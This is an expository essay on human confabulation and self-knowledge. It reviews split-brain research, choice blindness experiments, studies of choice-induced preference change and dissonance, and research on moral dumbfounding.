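Some of these comparisons rest on very few trials. The man with the remnant named four of five objects placed in his left hand, which counted as a success, while a patient with a complete cut named three of five, which counted as a failure. T.J.'s results for touch are much more convincing. But a centimetre of tissue does seem to make a difference, which is a good reason to check what each patient's speaking hemisphere can find out rather than rely on the name of the operation.

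P.S. passed a check of that kind in the Scrabble trials. His answer about the shovel also suggests that he didn't know about the snow scene. Snow is the obvious reason to choose a shovel, so if he had known, he would probably have mentioned it instead of a chicken shed. The dispute therefore weakens the textbook claim that the hemispheres are always sealed off from each other more than it weakens this case.

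How far the case of P.S., a split-brain patient, applies to healthy people depends on whether he had one consciousness or two. When LeDoux and colleagues asked his right hemisphere what job he would pick, his left hand spelled out "automobile race", but in speech he usually said he would be a draftsman. They concluded that each hemisphere had its own consciousness. If they were right, P.S. was explaining a choice made by something like another person, and his first mistake was to think the choice was his own. Healthy people explaining their own choices are not in that position. If he had a single consciousness that could not put everything it perceived into words, his situation was more like theirs.

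### From P.S. to everyone else

Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the capacity behind the chicken-shed answer the "interpreter". Gazzaniga thinks everyone has one. In his view, the brain is a collection of specialised systems, and the interpreter, in the left hemisphere, constantly looks for reasons for events, including what the other systems do. He suggests that this may be why people feel unified despite having so many separate systems.

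Part of the evidence comes from a guessing game that George Wolford of Dartmouth College used. A light flashes at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order, and the player predicts each flash. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right 80% of the time. People look for a pattern instead and are right about 68% of the time, as expected if they guess "top" on 80% of trials but can't tell where the light will appear (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). According to the Scientific American article, the right hemispheres of split-brain patients settle on the better strategy, while their left hemispheres keep looking for a pattern and, when asked, always offer a theory about it.

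Healthy people play the game as the left hemisphere does, which connects the patients to everyone else. But their mistake is about the light. A player who says "I chose the bottom because I thought it was due" has a bad theory of the sequence but may be accurately explaining their guess. A habit of finding patterns that aren't there could make people worse at explaining themselves, but the game doesn't test that.

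In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), the philosopher Peter Carruthers uses confabulation to argue that we learn about our own judgments and decisions by interpreting ourselves, with the same faculty that we use to understand other people. The evidence we interpret includes our behaviour, circumstances, inner speech, mental images and feelings. Split-brain patients support this view because they do not seem to notice that they are interpreting. P.S., for example, did not present his explanation about the chicken shed as a guess. If an interpretation can feel like direct knowledge, our feeling that we know our own reasons directly is poor evidence that we do.

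The psychologist Nick Chater, in *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, goes further and denies that we have stable beliefs and desires to observe. In his view, the mind improvises explanations as fast as people ask for them. He treats the split brain as a test of this idea. If our explanations are only fluent inventions, the left hemisphere should still give a plausible but wrong explanation when it has no information about what the right hemisphere was doing.

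P.S. gave a wrong but plausible explanation, but this result also fits the opposite theory, that people usually know their reasons and guess when they don't. Such people would also talk about chicken sheds after an operation that cut off their access to the real reason. To tell the two theories apart, we need to know what people say when nothing has cut off the information.

As a radio announcer in the 1930s, Ronald Reagan described baseball games he could not see, using reports that came in by telegraph. He liked to tell of the day the wire went dead in the middle of a game and he invented one foul ball after another until it came back. His listeners had no way of knowing. Fluent commentary is therefore no proof that the announcer is receiving reports, but we can't tell from the story how often the wire failed. P.S. lacked information in a similar way because surgeons had cut the connection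 between his hemispheres. A healthy person could be just as good at inventing explanations but rarely need to.

Gazzaniga could reply that healthy brains also contain systems whose workings never reach speech. That may well be true, and the 1977 experiments are some evidence for it, but his argument would then depend on those experiments, because split-brain patients can't show how much information gets through an intact brain. These patients are also an odd group to generalise from, since there are few of them and all had severe epilepsy before their surgery. P.S.'s early seizures began on the left side of his brain, and his right hemisphere had more language than that of any other split-brain patient tested by then. LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed "what can exist, rather than what necessarily exists normally".

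The patients do not always invent something when they lack information. When researchers put an object in T.J.'s left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing, though she could locate touches on that hand. She was wrong, but she didn't make up an object. On another task she had to copy patterns with coloured blocks, and her right hand could not even arrange them in a square. She said that something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then copied five patterns out of six. Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter produced her explanation, but acknowledge that the case is an anecdote. Her explanation was also a fairly sensible guess for someone who suddenly couldn't do a simple visual puzzle. It is at most a confabulation, and unlike P.S.'s answer it doesn't justify what she did, since bad eyesight would not be a reason for putting the blocks in the wrong place.

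This evidence gives little support to Chater's stronger claim. We can call P.S.'s answer wrong only because there was a fact about why his left hand went to the shovel. Chater could fairly reply that having just seen some snow is not a stable belief or desire, but then the test provides no evidence about whether such beliefs and desires exist.

Carruthers's theory is easier to reconcile with the evidence, and it allows for a good deal of self-knowledge. Someone who has to interpret their own inner speech still has evidence that a bystander lacks. L.B., for example, explained that he had reached the right digit by counting, and his response times support this because they rose linearly with the size of the number.

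## Swapped photographs: people who defend a choice they did not make

P.S., the split-brain patient, explained a choice without knowing the real reason for it. In 2005 Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, of Lund University in Sweden, and two colleagues published an experiment that used a card trick to put healthy people in a similar position. Participants chose one photograph, received a different one, and explained why they had picked it. Johansson and Hall called the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

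Swapping the photographs can expose a false reason in a single answer. If someone explains their choice by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face has, that feature cannot be why they chose the other face.

### The card trick

In each round, the experimenter held up photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The participant pointed to one, and the experimenter laid both photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. The participant picked it up and, in some rounds, explained the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter had hidden a copy of the other face behind each photograph. He slid the hidden card across instead and covered the chosen photograph with his sleeve. The participant saw neither face for about two seconds.

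The 2005 paper, reprinted in Johansson's *Choice Blindness* (2006), describes 120 participants. Two saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and the team excluded them. The other 118 went through 354 swaps in total, and the number they noticed depends on how one counts.

| Way of counting | Swaps noticed |
|---|---|
| Participants reacted when they picked up the card | 46 of 354 (13%) |
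| The same, with dissimilar faces and unlimited time to choose | No more than 27% |
| Reactions, plus anything participants later claimed to have noticed | No more than 26% |
| The same, leaving out every round after a participant's first detection | Significantly lower |

The count of later claims is generous because interviewers asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it sort through the photographs and pick out the false ones. If they had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, they would have recorded only one late detection. The team left out rounds after a first detection because someone who has caught one swap watches for the next, and people are not normally on the lookout for such tricks.

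Before revealing the trick, the interviewers asked people who had reported nothing whether they would notice if somebody swapped the faces in such an experiment, and 84% said they would. It would be strange to say this after knowingly keeping quiet about three swaps, though some participants may still have noticed more than they admitted. Johansson and Hall have no doubt that most people would spot the swaps immediately if they were looking for them, so the result applies to people with no reason to be suspicious.

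### Reasons that fit the wrong face

Participants who overlooked a swap could still say "I don't know" instead of inventing a reason, and some did. Others gave reasons that fitted only the photograph in their hand. One called the woman "radiant" and added, "I like earrings!", although the woman this participant had chosen wore none.

Three raters sorted the explanations people gave for swaps they had not noticed. All three agreed that 13.3% of the explanations were specific to the wrong face, meaning that they described something the chosen face lacked. Another 11.2% described something only the chosen face had. For example, one person said "Because she was smiling" while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Most of the rest, such as praise for "a nice shape of the face", would have suited either face.

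About one explanation in eight was certainly wrong about the choice, and the true share could be far higher. Johansson's team treats the answers about the original face as unquestionably truthful. Those answers show that participants remembered something about that face, but nobody varied the smile to test whether it had affected the choice.

If the participant who liked earrings meant them as the reason for the earlier choice, the answer was a rationalisation. But this participant, like P.S., may have understood the question differently, perhaps as "What do you like about her?"

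### Real and invented reasons in the same words

Johansson and Hall expected people to sound less certain, give less detail and show less enthusiasm when they defended a face they had rejected. Raters who did not know which answers followed a swap found no difference on any of these points. People questioned their own choice more often after a swap ("Why did I choose her? She looks very masculine!"), but in only 5% of cases.

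Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, used new answers from 80 people to compare more closely 228 explanations of ordinary choices with 163 that followed an unnoticed swap. They counted pauses, laughter, pronouns, long words, hedges such as "perhaps", and many other features. They also used software that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, based on which words usually appear together.

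The researchers found two differences, both only in answers where the interviewer had encouraged people to talk for up to a minute. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words in explanations of ordinary choices and 7.8% after a swap. For positive adjectives, the figures were 4.7% and 3.7%. They had tried more than 30 measures, most of them on short and long answers separately, so chance alone would produce two or three such differences. Neither difference appeared when they checked the answers from 2005.

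People may invent their ordinary reasons too. A participant who receives the photograph they chose may also look at it, find something to like and offer that as the reason. The answer would then fit the choice only because nobody had swapped the card. The 2005 paper describes this possibility as a radical view, on which confabulation would be the norm and truthful reporting "something that needs to be argued for".

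Alternatively, the measures may have been too coarse to reveal where an answer came from. The word counts did find more than 20 differences between men's and women's answers. But Johansson and colleagues also mention research on lying, which suggests that wording may reveal little. Although liars know their stories are false, carefully tuned software can tell lies from truth by their wording only about 60% to 65% of the time, and untrained people do no better than guessing. This difficulty isn't taken as evidence that honest people make up their stories too.

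The lying research makes the second reading more convincing, though it cannot rule out the first. An invented reason can evidently pass for a real one, which makes it hard to judge an explanation by how it sounds. We cannot tell from the comparison of wording how often ordinary reasons are invented. We also cannot explain the similarity by supposing that people reported their real reasons in both cases, because that does not fit answers like "I chose her because I love blondes", from someone who had chosen the dark-haired woman.

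In a commentary printed with the 2006 paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard of University College London objected that the choice was too trivial. Few people care much which of two strangers is prettier, they argued, and it may be easier to make up a reason than to accept that one's own action has gone wrong. They suggested testing moral decisions instead. Hall and his co-authors replied that many people have strong opinions about faces. They concluded only that introspection about some decisions "may (sometimes) be confabulatory".

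### Jam, morals, votes and pensions

The Lund team had already tested the swap in a supermarket. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over between tastings and serve the rejected jam as the preferred one. Even when the flavours were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, shoppers immediately objected to no more than a fifth of the swaps. They rated the samples as easy to tell apart whether or not they had overlooked a swap.

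Higher stakes did not help shoppers notice the swaps either. Hall and colleagues promised half of them that they could take home the product they chose. This made no difference for jam, and for tea the shoppers promised a gift noticed fewer swaps than the others (19.6% against 46.3%). The supermarket study is better evidence that people overlook swaps than that they invent reasons, because the researchers did not report whether the explanations fitted the jam that shoppers had not chosen.

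Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did check the explanations people gave for moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, they gave 160 people a survey on a clipboard. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned the first page over the back of the clipboard, a patch of glue pulled off a strip of paper, revealing the opposite statements underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that a government should be forbidden to read email now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted.

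Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversed statements. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching the reversals than others. People were more likely to object when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals when they had marked the end of the scale.

Independent raters then read transcripts of people defending their answers and judged where each speaker stood, without knowing which answers the experimenters had reversed. Their judgments matched the reversed ratings (a correlation of 0.71) at least as well as they matched the unaltered ones (0.59). 53% of the participants argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

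These arguments cannot have produced the original ratings, which expressed the opposite view. But they need not have been invented, as the reason about the earrings was. Someone who opposes surveillance usually knows the case for it and may think it has some force, so they can make that case sincerely when a form in their own handwriting shows it as their view. Trusting the form is also fairly sensible, because people often misread a question or tick the wrong box. Nearly all those who objected assumed they had done so.

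In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked people in Ireland to divide an imaginary pension among several funds. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one of the chosen funds before showing the portfolio on a screen. They ended the session as soon as a participant caught a swap. The overall detection rate is therefore a range, because it depends on whether people who caught the first swap would also have caught the second.

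| What people chose or rated | Participants | Swaps they noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | 180 shoppers, who tried both jam and tea | 33.3% |
| Tea | The same shoppers | 32.2% |
| Moral statements | 160 | 47.2% |
| Pension funds | 98 | 28.5% to 37.2% |

The explanations in the pension study differ from those in the moral survey. Among people who overlooked a swap, 62% of responses kept to the person's original preferences, and only 20% implied a substantial change. Replacing one fund out of several is a milder change than reversing an opinion, so people could miss the swap and still describe what they wanted from their investments largely accurately.

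### What an interview can recover

The French researcher Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues thought the Lund team had asked the question in the wrong way. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), they repeated the experiment with photographs but added a guided interview about some of the choices. The interviewer helped participants recall and describe the moment of choosing in detail, including what had drawn their attention and how they had decided. With this help, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with about 20% in the Lund experiments.

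Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that coaching might improve introspection. Petitmengin's team accept that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but argue that this is a matter of attention and that people can learn how they made a decision if someone helps them to look. The rise in detection is large, and no interview could have brought the information back if it had vanished once the choice was over.

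However, noticing a swap is easier than knowing one's reasons. Someone who has spent several minutes recalling a face with short hair will object to a photograph of a woman with long hair, even if they have no idea why they preferred the first one. The card trick provides no independent check on what caused the choice. The result is evidence against treating choice blindness as a fixed limit on self-knowledge, but it is weaker support for the reasons people give in everyday life, without a trained interviewer's help.

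### When the false choice sticks

Some effects of an invented reason last longer than the conversation. In an early computer version of the experiment, which Johansson also describes, 20 students chose between pairs of faces and rated each face straight afterwards. The program swapped the faces in three of 15 rounds. In a surprise memory test at the end, the students correctly identified the face they had originally chosen for 92% of the unswapped pairs, but for only 33% of the pairs where they had not noticed a swap.

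A score of 33% suggests that the swap had drawn people towards the wrong face, since someone who remembered nothing and guessed would be right half the time. People may overlook swaps mainly when they hardly preferred either face, and may soon forget such faint preferences, but forgetting alone would lower the score only to about 50%. The 33% figure rests on a few dozen swaps at most, so it is rough.

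In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether the swaps changed people's preferences as well as their memories. Participants chose a second time between the same pairs and later rated the faces one by one. They became more likely to choose a face they had first rejected if the experimenter had presented it as their choice, and they also found these faces more attractive when they saw them alone. A participant who then said "I like her earrings" could be accurately describing a current preference, even though the earrings did not explain the first choice.

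Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, looked for the same effect in voters shortly before the Swedish general election of 2010. Participants marked how they intended to vote on a line running from one coalition to the other, then answered 12 questions on which the coalitions disagreed. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain. The experimenter then added up the answers, and 92% of them accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp.

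When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 15.9 millimetres towards the false total on a 100-millimetre line. The average movement was 1.7 millimetres in a group whose answers had not been altered. Hall and colleagues report that 48% of participants were willing to consider changing coalition, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Only 10% switched from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other, while 19% went from supporting a side to being undecided.

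Voters elsewhere have not always responded this way. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, carried out in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. People there were also less confident in altered answers even when they did not notice the alteration, so some people may sense that something is wrong without being able to say what. In the Swedish supermarket, unnoticed swaps had not changed people's confidence. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made US voters see themselves as more open to rival candidates, at least for the moment.

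None of this shows whether inventing reasons changes a person's opinion. The false answer sheet alone might change it, since a voter who believes that her answers favour the other coalition has grounds to reconsider. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Thomas Strandberg and colleagues separated the two influences. Some participants only confirmed the altered answers, while others also had to argue for them. Both groups' opinions shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was still there a week later. It was considerably larger among those who had argued for the answers, and a second experiment gave the same result. So people seem more likely to adopt an opinion they never held if they have given a reason for it.

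### Brehm's household goods and a statistical trap

Psychologists had studied how choices affect preferences long before the swapped-photograph experiments. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household items such as a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio. He let each student choose one of two items to keep, then asked them to rate the items again. On average, ratings rose for the chosen items and fell for the rejected ones. This "free-choice" experiment became standard evidence that people talk themselves into liking what they have chosen.

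Keith Chen and Jane Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that the ratings would move apart even if nobody's preferences changed. A rating is an imperfect measure of how much someone likes a thing, and her choice gives more information about it. Suppose every student first rates both the toaster and the lamp 5 out of 10, but half of them actually like the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 4, and the other half the reverse. If each student then chooses the item she prefers, and the errors in the second ratings average out to zero, the chosen items will average 6 and the rejected ones 4.

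| | Real liking throughout | First rating | Average second rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item she chooses | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Item she rejects | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The chosen item appears to have gained a point and the rejected item to have lost one, although every student likes both exactly as much as before. The researcher has merely used the choice to sort the items into those first rated too low and those first rated too high. To test this argument, Chen and Risen had some people evaluate the items twice before choosing. The evaluations still moved apart in the direction of the choice, which came too late to have caused the movement.

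This objection applied to half a century of experiments, and researchers have looked for designs that avoid it. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot and two colleagues asked people to choose between holiday destinations whose names supposedly flashed up too quickly to read. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols, so the choice could not reveal any existing preference. People still rated a destination more highly after learning that they had "chosen" it, but not when a computer had chosen for them.

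The swapped-photograph experiments avoid the artefact that Chen and Risen identified in a different way. A participant's real choice reveals a preference for the face that the experimenter took away, so the artefact would push later ratings towards that face. Johansson and Hall found that ratings moved in the opposite direction.

In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Maya Enisman and two colleagues combined 43 studies that had dealt with the problem in various ways. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as small to moderate. Chen and Risen were right that the original experiment could not prove its conclusion, but the conclusion has held up fairly well.

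### Dissonance without much choice

The traditional explanation of Brehm's result is cognitive dissonance, a theory that Leon Festinger set out in 1957. It holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs or actions clash, and change one of them to relieve it. A student who has given up a good radio can relieve this discomfort through rationalisation, by deciding that the radio was not so good.

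A large test of the theory used another of its classic experiments, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that people who feel free to refuse will feel more dissonance and change their opinion more than people who feel they had to write the essay, because they have no excuse for writing it. David Vaidis, Willem Sleegers and many colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. They found no significant difference between participants who had a lot of choice and those who had little.

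However, people who wrote against their own opinion ended up closer to the view in their essay than people who wrote about something neutral. Writing the essay made them think of arguments, and they may have found some of these persuasive, which could explain the shift without dissonance. The same explanation would fit Strandberg's participants, whose opinions moved further when they had to argue for the altered answers.

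The 2024 result is a serious problem for one well-known demonstration of dissonance. It has little bearing on Brehm's experiment, where people chose between goods and did not write an essay. It also does not settle whether discomfort plays a part in other cases, such as when people excuse behaviour they are ashamed of.

### Whether rationalising is useful

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020) that inventing reasons for an action and then coming to believe them may be useful. Much human behaviour comes from habit, instinct and social custom, without reasoning about beliefs and goals. These influences often carry good information, because habits tend to survive when they bring rewards, and evolution and culture have shaped instincts and customs over a long time. A person who asks what beliefs and goals would have made an action sensible can extract some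 of that information and use it in later reasoning.

Suppose a man washes his hands before dinner only because his parents drilled him to. When asked why, he says it stops him from getting ill. This is a rationalisation, since he did not wash them to avoid illness. But the belief is true, and he can infer from it that he should also wash his hands after handling raw chicken, which the habit did not teach him. Cushman calls rationalisation a "useful fiction" because it misdescribes why a person acted but can still improve what they do next.

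The argument holds only if the behaviour worked for a reason the person can guess. If the man also avoids walking under ladders out of superstition and concludes that ladders bring bad luck, he has drawn a false belief from a habit that may be sensible, because people on ladders drop things. When a custom serves no purpose, rationalising it can only make it harder to give up.

In a commentary published with Cushman's article, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn raised a more basic objection, about the purpose of rationalisation. He argued that when people rationalise to reduce dissonance, they are protecting their view of themselves as competent, moral and consistent. This may be useful because it keeps up their motivation, but that benefit doesn't depend on whether the resulting beliefs are true. On Cushman's account, by contrast, the benefit comes from extracting true beliefs and worthwhile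 goals.

Quilty-Dunn's account fits excuses well. A manager who has hired a friend has an obvious motive to believe that the friend was the best candidate, but the hiring is no evidence of that. The account fits the photographs less well, because people who receive the wrong face have done nothing foolish or shameful, yet their preferences still shift towards it. They seem to treat the card as evidence of their own taste, which is roughly what Cushman would expect. That inference is usually sound outside a laboratory, where people are normally holding the thing they picked, but it misleads them in the experiment because the experimenter has swapped the photographs by sleight of hand.

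## Moral verdicts that outlast the reasons for them

In the photograph experiments, researchers took away the choices people had made and left them to supply reasons. In a study from 2000, an interviewer instead challenged people's reasons for a moral verdict, one after another, to see whether they would give up the verdict too. They usually kept it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who helped run the study, used it to argue that moral reasoning usually comes after the verdict and defends it.

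### The siblings and the devil's advocate

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) gave about 30 students at the University of Virginia stories about people who break a taboo but apparently hurt nobody. In one, an adult brother and sister have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, feel closer afterwards, keep it secret and decide not to do it again. In another, a woman cooks and eats a piece of a human corpse.

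The interviewer then played devil's advocate with anyone who disapproved. He or she pointed out the contraception to students who mentioned inbreeding, told those who expected emotional damage that there had been none, and told those who called the act disgusting that this did not make it wrong. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, a difference of about four people in such a small group. Many of the others finally said something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong."

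The researchers called this state "moral dumbfounding", which they defined as "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons". In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt recalled that some students seemed flustered, while others calmly said that it was just wrong. His student Scott Murphy called the calm ones "comfortably dumbfounded".

68% of the students still condemned the siblings, but not all of them were necessarily dumbfounded, since some may have thought that the argument had not refuted their reasons. Lund University issued the study as a 29-page departmental report, and it never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Even so, it was the only evidence for dumbfounding for almost two decades, as *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

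### A lawyer rather than a judge

The siblings became famous through Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*. Psychologists such as Lawrence Kohlberg had thought that people reach moral verdicts by reasoning, much as a judge weighs harm, rights and fairness before ruling. Haidt proposed that the verdict usually comes first, as an intuition, which he defined as a moral judgment that appears suddenly, without any awareness of having worked it out. Reasoning begins when somebody asks for a justification, and it works like a lawyer building a case. (This is generous to judges, whose written opinions may also defend a decision they have already made.)

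Haidt's model still gives reasoning some influence, mainly between people. One person's argument can change another's verdict, though Haidt thinks it does so by triggering a new intuition in the listener rather than by the force of its logic. People also pick up verdicts from their friends without hearing any argument. Someone thinking alone may imagine another person's position and come to feel differently. They may also reason their way to a conclusion against their intuition, but Haidt expects this to be rare and to happen mostly when the intuition is weak. The model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should make them, and Haidt presents it as a plausible alternative to the older view rather than an established fact.

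Researchers led by Elliot Turiel found that people who opposed abortion tended to believe that life begins at conception, and took this to mean that the belief had led to the verdict. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could equally have led to the belief, since the correlation would be the same. This is a good objection, but it also applies to some of his own evidence. In an earlier study of harmless but offensive acts, he and two colleagues found that people's verdicts correlated more closely with whether watching the act would bother them than with whether they thought it harmful. But people may be bothered by an act because they think it is wrong.

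A reason can also produce an intuitive verdict. Haidt counts intuition as a kind of cognition, and a person may respond to a danger, or apply a rule they learned long ago, without noticing any steps. Someone who says "I just know" is describing how the verdict felt, which doesn't show what produced it.

### Reasons the interviewer had ruled out

If students did not believe that the siblings' act was harmless, they still had a reason to condemn it. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, but the claim that their relationship would not suffer averaged only 25, and the claim that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them averaged 20.

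Royzman and his colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. These students could choose reasons from a list and add their own. The interviewer went through the siblings' precautions and ended by saying "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3. At some point in the interview, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

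The 21 participants looked dumbfounded, yet all of them later said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they should not have dropped their reasons. Most said they had felt under pressure or had thought they were supposed to answer as if there had been no harm. The interviewer had changed what they were willing to say much more than what they believed.

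The original interviewers were also strict about what counted as a reason. In another task, they invited students to drink juice into which they had dipped a sterilised cockroach. When students still refused after hearing that there was no risk of disease, the interviewers treated them as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues object that finding a drink revolting is a good reason to refuse it.

In their third study, 53 students answered surveys several weeks apart. Only 14 believed both that the siblings' act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. Ten of these 14 thought the act was OK. The researchers interviewed the other four. One changed her verdict, one changed her general principle, and one explained that he had only meant that society disapproves. The fourth kept both his principle and his verdict, although he admitted they were inconsistent.

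Royzman and colleagues therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53. That figure may understate how common it is, because most of the 53 either approved of the act or had a reason not to. The verdicts of the 14 who had no reason to condemn the siblings are more informative, and most of the 14 did not condemn them. But Haidt's point about abortion applies here too. The students gave their verdicts four weeks before they said whether they believed the story, so those who condemned the siblings may have concluded afterwards that there must have been harm. Royzman and colleagues accept that this is possible, but reply that someone who sincerely believes in the harm still has a reason to disapprove, whatever the source of the belief. Such a person is not dumbfounded, but a belief that resulted from the verdict cannot have caused it.

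### Changing the reason to see if the verdict changes

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, tested whether thoughts of harm can affect a verdict by drawing people's attention to the risk of harm, which the original stories had not ruled out. People condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because the driver could have killed someone. The siblings took a risk too, since they could not have known that everything would turn out well.

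The researchers gave 636 people either the story about cannibalism or a version of the incest story about first cousins. Some then read about three ways the act could have caused harm, while others read about three harmless ways events could have gone differently. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, thinking about possible harm raised the average rating from 4.57 to 5.04 for the cousins and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibal. These effects are small, and the descriptions of harm may have worked partly by making people feel worse about the act. Still, they show that a reason against the act can change the verdict, at least when somebody points it out.

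Thinking about reasons beforehand can also affect people's moral verdicts. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, had people judge moral dilemmas. They told some participants to go with their gut reaction and others to think of reasons to justify their answers. In all three experiments, the answers of those who thought about reasons depended more on whether a moral norm required or prohibited the action. Haidt's model allows for reasoning to affect verdicts in this way but predicts that it is uncommon. Because the researchers instructed people to think of reasons, the experiments cannot show how often people do so unprompted.

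### Agreeing with a reason

In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that Royzman's team were too quick to credit people with a reason. The team had asked students whether they agreed with certain principles, but agreeing with a principle does not show that it produced the verdict. In the paper's example, John suggests a swim and Pat says no because getting changed and dried is too much effort. John adds that there is a surfing competition, so the beach will be packed, and Pat says, "Yeah, exactly!" The crowd would justify staying away, but Pat had decided before he heard about it.

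McHugh's team ran three online studies of the sibling story. Participants explained their verdict in their own words, read counterarguments, and then chose between "There is nothing wrong", "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason" and "It's wrong and I can provide a valid reason". The second answer counted as dumbfounding. The researchers calculated how often dumbfounding occurred under different rules for deciding which participants already had a reason.

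| Participants left out because they had a reason | Dumbfounded, study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or agreed that breaking a norm is wrong in itself | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
| Only those who had also given that reason in their own words | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |

The middle row uses the rule from the 2015 study, and the largest sample suggests that dumbfounding persists even under this rule. The rule is also flawed, because in the third study it excluded 66 of the 125 people who said the siblings did nothing wrong, on the grounds that they had a reason to condemn what the siblings did. These people's beliefs about harm or norms had not led them to condemn it.

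The bottom row goes too far the other way, because it assumes that a reason people didn't write down had no influence on them. McHugh's team also tested whether people applied the harm principle consistently, by asking whether boxing and contact sports are wrong. Almost nobody passed, but we can infer little from this about how they judged the siblings, because a person can think that some risks are worth taking and others are not.

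Other studies have found dumbfounding at similar rates. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017), in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, repeated the original interview and added a computer version, in which 16% to 20% of people admitted having no reason. *Just wrong?* extended the research to China, India, and a mixed sample mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. In China 17% of participants gave the dumbfounded answer about the siblings, as did 18% in India. The rates for cannibalism were higher, from 24% in India to 38% in one Chinese sample.

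*Just wrong?* also included a case in which someone pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. In India, 26% of participants said that this was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason, a larger share than said so about the siblings. The obvious reason is that the push kills the man, and it seems unlikely that a quarter of the participants overlooked this. They may have meant that they couldn't think of a reason that would answer the arguments they had just read. If so, some of those who said the same about the siblings probably meant this too.

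Some people may also find it hard to put a reason into words. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, report that people may offer fewer reasons when they are also doing another mental task. This could mean that people have reasons but need effort to express them, or that they normally use that effort to make reasons up.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues suggest that people learn certain acts are wrong without ever discussing why. In January 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults. A person who grows up hearing a verdict treated as beyond discussion may learn it thoroughly but have few reasons to give for it.

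### When the reason goes and the verdict stays

A student might condemn the siblings and give inbreeding as her reason. The interviewer then convinces her that pregnancy was impossible, but she condemns them as firmly as before. If she really has stopped worrying about pregnancy, her verdict does not depend on that reason alone. She may have a second reason, such as the damage to the family, that would have been enough by itself.

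She may also be applying a rule against incest, and inbreeding may be her reason for having the rule. Similarly, a driver who waits at a red light on an empty road is not dumbfounded when a passenger points out that nothing is coming. Royzman and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Of the students who thought breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, about 71% mentioned bad consequences in general when asked for a deeper reason.

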